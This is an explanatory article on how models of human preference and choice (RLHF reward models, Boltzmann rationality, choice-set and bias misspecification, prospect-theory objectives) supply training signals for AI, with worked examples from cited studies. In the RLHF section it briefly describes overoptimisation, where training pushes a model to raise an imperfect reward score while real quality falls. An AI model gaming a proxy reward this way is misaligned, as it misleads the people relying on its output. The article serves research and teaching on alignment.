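# Human models as training signals for AI: how much of human psychology a learned model must capture

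## What a human model is and how it produces a training signal

A human model is a program, learned from data or written by hand, that predicts what people prefer, judge, believe or do. Psychologists and economists build such models to understand people. AI developers also use them as stand-ins for people when training another AI system. The system in training produces an answer or an action, and the human model returns a score, a choice between two answers or a reply in a conversation. This output is the training signal, which a learning algorithm uses to make the system more likely to repeat what drew a good response.

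The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the success of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and RLHF applies it to goals that people recognise when they see them but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one of three methods that developers now combine in post-training, the later stages that turn a text-predicting model into an assistant. Instruction fine-tuning uses examples to teach the question-and-answer format. Preference training, which includes RLHF, shapes style and the subtler qualities people like. Training on verifiable rewards covers problems with a checkable answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, and needs no human model because a program checks the answer and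 supplies the reward. Human models matter for the many other tasks where the only available standard is what people think of the result.

### Why developers train against a model of people

A person can't grade every attempt a system makes when learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as it can for the Atari games and simulated robot movements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers instead showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 700 they collected for each robot task took between 35 minutes and an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and a neural network fitted to their answers graded the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated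 robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

Language is more expensive to judge because somebody has to read it. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. Human judgements also take time to collect. A small contract with a data vendor, worth roughly half a million dollars, runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. Teams have to book labellers for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. The judgements also become less useful as training changes the model, because they help most when they concern the outputs of the current model or a closely related one.

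According to Lambert, human preference data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while cheaper AI-generated data has little noise but is systematically biased. Collecting more data averages out the noise but not the bias. The developers of the latest models have not disclosed how they divide their data between the two.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Classic RLHF has three steps: people compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. It uses comparisons because telling a better answer from a worse one is much easier than writing a good one.

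*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. A labeller read a post and picked the better of two summaries, and the published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. For the second step, the researchers took a language model that could already summarise and added a final layer that outputs a single number. The resulting network, called the reward model, takes in a post and a summary and returns a score.

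No labeller ever wrote down a score, so something has to connect scores to choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

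If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the exponentials of the scores are 3.32 and 1.49. Dividing 3.32 by their sum, 4.81, gives 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A. The prediction depends only on the gap of 0.8 between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

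Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. For each comparison, the algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B, and the less expected choice, B, shifts the scores more than twice as much. Over many choices, these shifts cancel out when the predicted rate equals the real one. If 69% of labellers pick A, the gap between the scores therefore settles at 0.8.

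The size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. A spelling mistake that every labeller notices can produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that most of them overlook.

In the third step the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_0$ for the model it started from and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the full reward for a summary $y$ of a post $x$ is

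$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

A summary that training has made ten times as probable receives a penalty of $2.3\lambda$. The penalty keeps the outputs varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because its scores are unreliable on other text. Training too hard against an imperfect score raises the score but lowers real quality, which researchers call overoptimisation.

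*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. It produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They first wrote example answers, which gave a dataset of about 13,000 prompts for ordinary supervised training. To train the reward model, they ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so every reward came from the reward model. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

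Reward models trained on the choices of most of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, and the choices of labellers left out of training 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so on familiar material the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a colleague's choice would have. These figures are averages over the prompts and outputs that the developers collected, and they do not measure accuracy on new kinds of output. The preferences also came from few people. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

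### The theory of choice inside the formula

A rule that connects what a person wants to what the person does is a choice model. The Bradley-Terry formula is one, so even the plainest reward model contains a small theory of human psychology. Christiano and colleagues trace it to the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which comes from mathematical psychology. In AI research the general version usually goes by the name Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics with the same shape. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it for a person who picks an option $c$ from a set $C$:

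$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the value of the option to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options and $\beta$ equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and the 69% in the earlier example becomes 50%. At $\beta = 5$ it becomes 98%, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person always takes the best option. Comparisons alone cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the scores, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Developers can therefore fix $\beta$ at 1 and let the scale of the scores adjust, though this treats all labellers as equally reliable and all questions as equally easy.

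There are arguments for the rule beyond convenience. Jeon and colleagues derive Boltzmann rationality for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, assuming only how far short of the best the person falls. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites another derivation, in which a person starts out indifferent and has a limited amount of energy, $\beta$, for finding out which action is best.

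Both derivations describe people whose mistakes don't favour any kind of option over another of equal value. In a Boltzmann model, a person errs more often when options are close in value and hardly ever when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, since people slip at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. This caps predictions at 95% and lowers the 69% in the example to 67%. The small psychological addition helped in their early experiments.

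### Scoring, interpreting and acting

Human models do three different jobs in training, and being good at one is no guarantee of being good at another.

The first job is to score outputs. This can be done by a reward model or by a language-model judge, a general-purpose language model that grades answers according to written instructions. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of separate criteria with a weight for each. A reward model's standard comes from the comparisons it was fitted to, while a judge's comes from what it learned in training about how people evaluate text, narrowed by any rubric it is given. The training loop uses the score in much the same way whichever model produced it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that a reward model serves as a target for optimisation and does not accurately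 represent human values.

A choice model does the second job, interpreting behaviour. People reveal what they want in many ways besides answering comparison questions, such as demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices, and for each one they ask which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's movement up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the movement the robot was about to complete. The press is then a choice between two movements, and the robot can use the choice model in reverse to infer what the person values from what they chose.

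Suppose the robot initially considers two possibilities equally likely: completing the movement is worth 2 points more to the person than stopping, or 2 points less. With $\beta$ at 1, a person presses the switch 12% of the time in the first case and 88% of the time in the second, so after one press the robot should assign the second case a probability of 88%. If it assumes the person is more erratic, with $\beta$ at 0.25, the same press raises that probability only to 62%. The robot's conclusion from the same evidence therefore depends on the psychology it assumes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) warns that a choice model that can't explain what people do when their goal is known can't recover an unknown goal from their behavior.

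The third job of a human model is to act as a person. A user simulator, today usually a language model, writes the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test an assistant without real users.

These jobs require a model to capture different things about people. A scorer only has to rank outputs correctly and can leave out everything else. An interpreter has to distinguish what someone wants from the slips and habits that also shaped their choice. A simulator has to reproduce those slips, because an assistant trained only on clear and patient users will be unprepared for others. The jobs also overlap, since developers use a choice model to fit a reward model and afterwards use only the reward model's scores.

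### Breadth and depth

A human model can be narrow or general in breadth or in depth. Breadth is the range of tasks and people it covers. Depth is how much it represents beyond preference: what a person believes and notices, how far ahead they can plan, and which biases affect their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for depth. People are subject to framing effects and loss aversion, they lack the time and memory to work out the best option, and they act for reasons that a single number cannot represent. A Boltzmann model represents none of this separately and uses one parameter, $\beta$, to account for every departure from the best choice.

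The Reddit reward model of Stiennon and colleagues is narrow, because it covers one kind of text, and shallow, because it reduces a labeller's verdict to a score.

InstructGPT's reward model was broad but shallow. Its prompts covered story writing, open questions, brainstorming, chat and summarising, but its output was again a single number, with no record of what the labeller knew or overlooked. It also covered a wider range of tasks than of people or languages, with about 40 labellers and over 96% of the text in English.

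A human model can include a single fact about the mind, such as that people learn, without trying to cover the rest of human behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still finding out what is good. At each moment the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, but applies it to their current estimate of each option's value instead of the true value. The estimates may be badly wrong at first, but the model requires their total error to grow more slowly than time, so the average error shrinks towards zero. An observer using this model can attribute an early bad choice to inexperience, whereas an observer assuming ordinary Boltzmann rationality would have to treat it as evidence of the person's preferences or as noise.

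Broad and deep models are the newest kind. Researchers train a single network on people's recorded behaviour in many different psychology experiments, to predict errors and habits as well as preferences in situations that were not in its training data. A fully general human model would be of this kind.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 study, drew an early version of a related distinction in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. A narrow system learns the goals the person is pursuing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. Christiano thought the ambitious project very hard, because people give inconsistent answers to simple questions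 about what they value, and the system would have to extend those answers to situations nobody has faced. He also stated the main objection to the narrow project, which is that a sufficiently clever machine will make plans far better than human ones, and knowing someone's short-term goals may not be enough to judge those plans.

He replied that narrow learning can achieve more than it seems to, because a system can learn that people want to remain in effective control of it and can keep asking them questions as circumstances change. His distinction concerns which goals a system learns, whereas breadth and depth concern how much of the person it represents, so a system that learns only narrow goals may still need a deep model of the person. Fixing a bug, for example, may require some depth if the programmer has misunderstood what the program does. His reply still bears on human models, because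 a system that keeps collecting fresh judgements has less need for a model that stays accurate far from its data.

Collecting new human judgements is expensive and slow, however, which is why developers turned to a model. A narrow, shallow model is easy to fit and to check against its own labellers, but training pushes the assistant towards outputs those labellers never saw. A deeper model might still predict people's judgements of those outputs correctly, but it needs more data and more assumptions about the mind, any of which may be false. It also places a detailed account of human weaknesses inside the training process. The question is how much of a person a model must capture before its score can be trusted on unfamiliar outputs, and at what point further knowledge of people does more harm than good.

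## How much psychology is needed to interpret human feedback

The goals a system infers from a person's behaviour depend on what its choice model assumes the person can do. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a simulated person walks across a small grid to collect a reward. A small reward is close by, and a larger one is further away, past a hole. A person who plans far enough ahead walks round the hole to the larger reward, but one who plans only four moves ahead never considers it and walks to the small one. An observer who assumes full foresight infers from this second walk that the person values the far reward little more than the near one.

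An observer who wrongly assumes that a short-sighted person has full foresight can quickly become confident in a conclusion the behaviour does not support. Suppose the near reward is worth 1, and the observer thinks the far reward is equally likely to be worth 4 or 1. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, a person with full foresight would choose the near reward 5% of the time if the far one is worth 4, and 50% of the time if it is worth 1. Seeing the person walk to the near reward once therefore raises this observer's probability that the far one is worth only 1 from 50% to 91%, and seeing three such walks raises it to 99.9%. An observer who knows the person is short-sighted expects the same walk in both cases, so their estimate stays at 50%.

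### Known and unknown irrationality

To find out how much such errors matter, Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation, the standard description of a perfect planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

The value of a situation $s$ is what the best action $a$ yields on average, which is the immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the next situation $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks the next situation's value because it comes later. The researchers altered one part of the equation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational person, each with an adjustable severity.

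| Irrationality | What changes in the equation | How the person behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum | Usually but not always picks the better action |
| Illusion of control | The probabilities | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | The probabilities | Overrates the chance of good or of bad outcomes |
| Prospect bias | The rewards | Weighs losses differently from gains |
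| Extremal | The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment and not the total |
| Myopic discount | The discount factor | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Myopic planning | The number of steps planned | Ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The shape of the discount | Discounts steeply at first and gently later |

The simulated people then acted in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. In the first part of the study, the observer knew which irrationality the person had and how severe it was. Many settings, especially extreme ones, made the person's reward function harder to infer than a perfect planner's. But every irrationality except prospect bias had at least one setting that made it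 easier to infer. With 30 steps of behaviour, fairly strong optimism made it easiest.

In one driving task, an observer learned less about a simulated driver's preferences when the driver planned further ahead. The driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but pulled off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged whatever the weight was. The observer gave the true weight a probability of about 50% for the three-step driver, 44% for the five-step driver and 25% for the seven-step driver, the last being the same as guessing.

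Chan and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn more about a person's preferences from Boltzmann-noisy choices than from perfectly rational ones. Suppose a person chooses between an action worth either 1 or 3 to them and an action worth 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, whichever value it has. A Boltzmann person with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% of the time if it is worth 3. The observer can therefore infer the action's value from how often the person takes it, but only if the observer knows $\beta$.

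In the second part, the observer always assumed Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 10$, whatever the person's real irrationality. In both the random worlds and the driving task, this wrong model increased the error by much more than the error varied between irrationalities when the observer's model was correct. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting guess. These results come from a few simulated worlds and put no upper limit on the error.

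The observer's model of a person's irrationality did not have to be exact to help. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong severity still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing a fixed planning horizon with steep discounting also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. But the observer did need a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. The researchers used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. Each simulated person had only one irrationality, while real people combine several, including some that psychologists may not have found yet.

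### Options the person never considered

A choice model also needs a list of the options the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts sits nearby in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The mistake is in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over all the options. If the list contains only the packet the shopper noticed, the purchase has a probability of 1 under any goal, and the robot learns nothing about the shopper's tastes. Adding the unseen packet makes that probability depend on the goal, so the robot wrongly treats the purchase as evidence of the shopper's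 tastes.

Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrations in four grids with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They drew the person's real options and the robot's list of assumed options at random, and measured how many points the robot lost compared with one given the real options. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, so the error often left the robot's best plan unchanged, but the averages differed much more. When both lists contained the best option, the average loss was within 0.04 points of zero. When only the robot's list contained it, the average loss was 0.23 points if that list also included all the person's real options, as in the peanut case, and 2.06 points, with a worst single loss of 24.7, if it left some out.

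The large losses come from cases where the robot infers the opposite of the person's preferences. In one case, the person could choose between two bad routes and demonstrated the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set of options that lacked the other bad route and included shorter routes with less lava. The demonstration therefore looked like the worst choice available, and the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long routes.

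Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. A long list is more likely to include options worse than the one the person picked, and those prevent a complete reversal. A longer list doesn't help with the shopper who overlooked the cheap peanuts, because the robot's list was already too long in that case. Random lists also understate the problem, since people's blind spots are systematic. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal", and so missed a route that avoided the lava by ending elsewhere. The robot lost 0.67 points because of this small mismatch.

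### What a comparison of behaviour expresses

Pairwise comparisons avoid most of this trouble because the person sees both options and the developer knows what they were, although the person may still hold false beliefs about them. But when the options are clips of behaviour, the model has to specify which feature of them the person compares. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward collected within each clip, called the partial return, and most later work has done the same.

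The main alternative is regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best decisions available. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study both in a delivery game where each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

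$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{partial return}(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the most the vehicle can still earn from a given position.

Suppose the destination is six moves away, so the best possible total is 44. In clip A, the vehicle makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. Its partial return is −1, and the nine moves it now needs to reach the destination would earn 41. In clip B, the vehicle makes three moves straight towards the destination. Its partial return is −3, but it can still earn 47. Clip A therefore has a regret of 4 and clip B a regret of 0. With $\beta$ at 1, the partial-return model predicts that a labeller will prefer clip A 88% of the time, and the regret model predicts 2%.

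A reward model that assumes partial return treats each preference as a comparison of the rewards collected during the clips. If a labeller prefers clip B because the vehicle is heading the right way, the model will misinterpret that preference and may learn that coins are bad or that the squares near the destination are valuable in themselves.

Knox and colleagues compared the regret and partial return models in 2022. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that regret fitted people's choices better and led to learned rewards closer to the true ones. The newer experiments also favor regret. Each included a control group that learned the rules of the game but was not taught how to compare clips. In all four experiments that compared the two models, choosing the option with less regret matched more of the control group's choices than choosing the one with the higher partial return. The match ranged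 from 56% to 73% for regret and from 49% to 60% for partial return.

Partial return remains popular because it is much simpler to compute. A regret model needs an estimate of the best possible future from each position, and that estimate changes whenever the learned reward changes. The choice between them makes little practical difference for most language-model training, because labellers judge single responses, for which the two models give the same predictions. It will matter more if people start comparing long conversations or multi-step tasks.

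When outcomes depend partly on chance, a model also has to separate good decisions from good luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where partial return captures that winning is better than losing, and regret captures that buying a ticket was a poor decision. A developer who wants to know both would need both kinds of judgement.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

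Assumptions about human psychology can be wrong in many ways, so a developer might prefer to make none and learn people's biases from data. This is difficult because different biases can explain the same behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work, but the behaviour alone also fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

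*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turns this into a general argument. It describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's skills and biases. It assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

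Every reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, because for any goal there is a planner that ignores the goal and produces exactly what the person does. If a system acts on this evidence without further assumptions, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that some absurd explanations are among the shortest. One is that the person wants nothing and follows fixed habits. Another is that the person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds. A third is that the person wants the opposite of what they do, and always fails completely. Any explanation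 must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain little more than that.

The same reasoning applies to the correct explanation. If a planner and a reward function together produce the observed behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward, make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, and get the same behaviour. These changes add only a few characters to the program. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something and is fairly good at getting it from one who wants the opposite and is fairly bad at getting it.

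Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable account has to explain how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as irrational, and people disagree about this with each other and sometimes with their own earlier judgement. All of the results on simplicity assume an ordinary programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. The sign reversal is enough to leave a person's goals undetermined even if the unproved claim is false.

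People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions and say that an AI system needs some too. Without them, a human model could predict a person's every action and still not determine what that person wants, because the competing explanations of the person's goals all predict the same actions.

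### Learning biases with a few assumptions

Shah and colleagues tested how far a system could get with weak assumptions of this kind. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added either that the system knows the person's goals in some tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal. Each task was a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator were a perfect planner, five planners with systematic biases, and a version of each of these six with Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much of the available reward a robot could collect by acting on the inferred goals.

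Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, a network trained as if they planned perfectly collected 67.0% of the available reward, and one trained as if they planned with Boltzmann noise collected 79.7%. A network that learned the planner collected 89.5% when it was given the goals behind 7,000 of the demonstrations. It collected 86.4% when it was given none of the goals but started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner. With neither the goals nor that starting point, it collected 2.6%, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

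The largest gains came from demonstrators who were both noisy and biased. One type of biased demonstrator gives in to a nearby temptation it had planned to pass. When noise was added to this type, assuming Boltzmann rationality yielded 77.3%, while learning the demonstrator's planner from known goals yielded 98.5%.

However, learning reduced performance because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planning algorithm collected 98.1% and the learned planner with known goals 86.9%. The exact algorithm, which assumed a near-perfect person, also beat the learned planners on all five biased demonstrators without noise, but it did badly on some of the noisy ones, collecting as little as 9%.

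The exact algorithm's success with biased people is compatible with the damage that Chan and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. In the grids of Shah and colleagues, a robot can collect most of the reward once it has found the best square, and a biased person who eventually gets there shows the robot where it is. Chan and colleagues scored the observer on the whole reward function, including how much each reward was worth. A rough choice model may be good enough for repeating a familiar task and still give a poor account of what the person wants, which becomes important when the task changes.

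Shah and colleagues recommend combining data-driven learning with what psychologists already know about particular biases. They also note that their strongest assumption, that a person plans in the same way across tasks, may fail when people use different rules of thumb in different domains.

### Building one known bias into training

Developers of language models have tried a simpler version of that middle course that builds a single finding from psychology into the training objective. The finding comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and perceive probabilities in a distorted way.

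*KTO* (2024) uses prospect theory to train a model from single verdicts. A person marks one answer as good or bad instead of comparing two, and training aims to increase the value that people would get from the outputs according to the theory. In the paper's experiments, this matched or outperformed methods that use comparisons, although each verdict carries less information than a comparison. *KTO* also argues that several existing training objectives work partly because they already reflect human biases, and that no single objective is best in every setting.

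*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) applies the theory's account of probability. Training on a model's latest outputs usually works better than training on a fixed set of older data. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because fresh outputs better match people's impression of what the model is likely to produce. They also examine the PPO algorithm, which limits how far a single update can change an output's probability. Engineers introduced this limit for stability, but Liu and colleagues prove that it also reproduces a human distortion of probability. When they built the distortion into three common training methods, models trained on older data matched models trained on fresh outputs, and training ran up to six times faster.

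Both papers show that an objective borrowed from psychology can train good models, but they provide weaker evidence that it works because it describes people correctly. Liu and colleagues found the same match on tasks with checkable answers, where no human judge has a bias to correct. The distortion may help there by making training more stable or by selecting more useful data. Neither method checks whether a particular person's verdict was a mistake, so neither solves the problem of the short-sighted walker.

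### Changing the question to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the choice model simple and tried to make people's answers fit it. They taught volunteers the scoring rules of the delivery game, so that everyone had the same known goal, then tried several ways of steering how the volunteers compared clips. The table gives the share of choices that matched the target rule in the control group and in the steered group.

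| Method | Target rule | People (steered / control) | Control | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's value on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show each clip's value on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
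| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the values had the largest effect on regret, but this only proves that people can be steered, since a developer who could calculate the values would already know the reward. Teaching is practical and had a clear effect within the same game. When volunteers moved to a new game, those taught the partial-return rule kept using it, but teaching regret made no difference. The regret group found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them.

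Rewording the question is the easiest method. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of the control group's question, "Which path do you prefer?", raised agreement with partial return by about ten points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change agreement with regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, rewording had no significant effect on how often people's choices matched the intended rule.

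Better agreement usually led to better learned rewards. With most methods, a reward model fitted to the steered answers produced near-optimal driving more often than one fitted to the control group's answers. In one exception, volunteers who learned the partial-return rule in the original game followed it closely, but the reward learned from their answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial-return model, which cannot always recover the true reward even from people who follow it.

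Volunteers taught the regret rule also agreed with it more often, averaging 6.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those taught partial return. A developer who steers people towards partial return gets answers that suit the simpler algorithm, but some contradict the labellers' own view of which behaviour is better. The experiments could check the learned reward against a scoring rule taught to everyone, but labellers who judge an assistant's work bring their own goals, and the developer has no such rule to check against.

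## How errors in the human model carry over to the learned reward

No choice model describes a real person exactly, so developers need to know how much a slightly wrong one distorts the reward they learn. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the human model must be perfect for the inferred reward to be useful. Each improvement to the model is worthwhile if the reward becomes more accurate as the model does, but better psychology guarantees nothing if even the smallest error could ruin the inference, since some error will always remain.

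### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. An observer records situations $s$ and the actions $a$ that a person takes in them. The reward depends on an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as how much reaching a goal is worth, and $\theta^*$ is its true value. The person follows a policy $\pi^*$, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The observer assumes a different policy, $\tilde\pi$, and picks the value $\tilde\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable under it. The reward error is the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

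For the model error they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that follow another. Suppose people choose the better of two options 88% of the time and the model predicts 73%. The divergence is

$$0.88 \ln\frac{0.88}{0.73} + 0.12 \ln\frac{0.12}{0.27} = 0.067$$

It is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if the model rules out something people actually do. The worst-case model error is the largest divergence in any situation, for any reward the person might have had:

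$$d^{\text{wc}} = \sup_{\theta}\, \sup_{s}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\big)$$

The average model error considers only the person's true reward, and weights each situation by how often the person visits it, written $w^*$:

$$d^{\text{w}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w^*}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

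A human model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in situations the person rarely meets. A small worst-case error rules this out because it keeps the model close to the person in every situation.

### How a tiny model error can ruin the inference

Hong and colleagues first prove that even a tiny worst-case error in the human model can produce a very large error in the learned reward. The result holds for any task with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, and for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. However small the allowed model error, there is a possible person who stays within it, whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, and for whom the observer's squared reward error is more than half the largest possible.

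In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person gets more reward from low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0, and from high numbers if $\theta$ is near 1. The observer assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is almost correct. But when $\theta$ is below 0.001, the person hugely overrates a tiny interval next to 1 and is a billion times more likely to pick a number there than the observer's model predicts. The observer sees the person choose 1 once and infers that $\theta$ is about 1, when it is really about 0.

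The model error is small because the interval is narrow. If the interval covers a trillionth of the range, the person picks from it about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.01.

Hong and colleagues consider this situation unlikely in practice, since the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. A recorded action can also be the most likely one and still be unrepresentative, because the person almost never takes actions close to it. In the example, a larger sample would consist almost entirely of other actions, which would indicate a low $\theta$. The construction also requires continuous actions. When people choose between two answers, a small divergence means the predicted rate of each choice is close to the real one.

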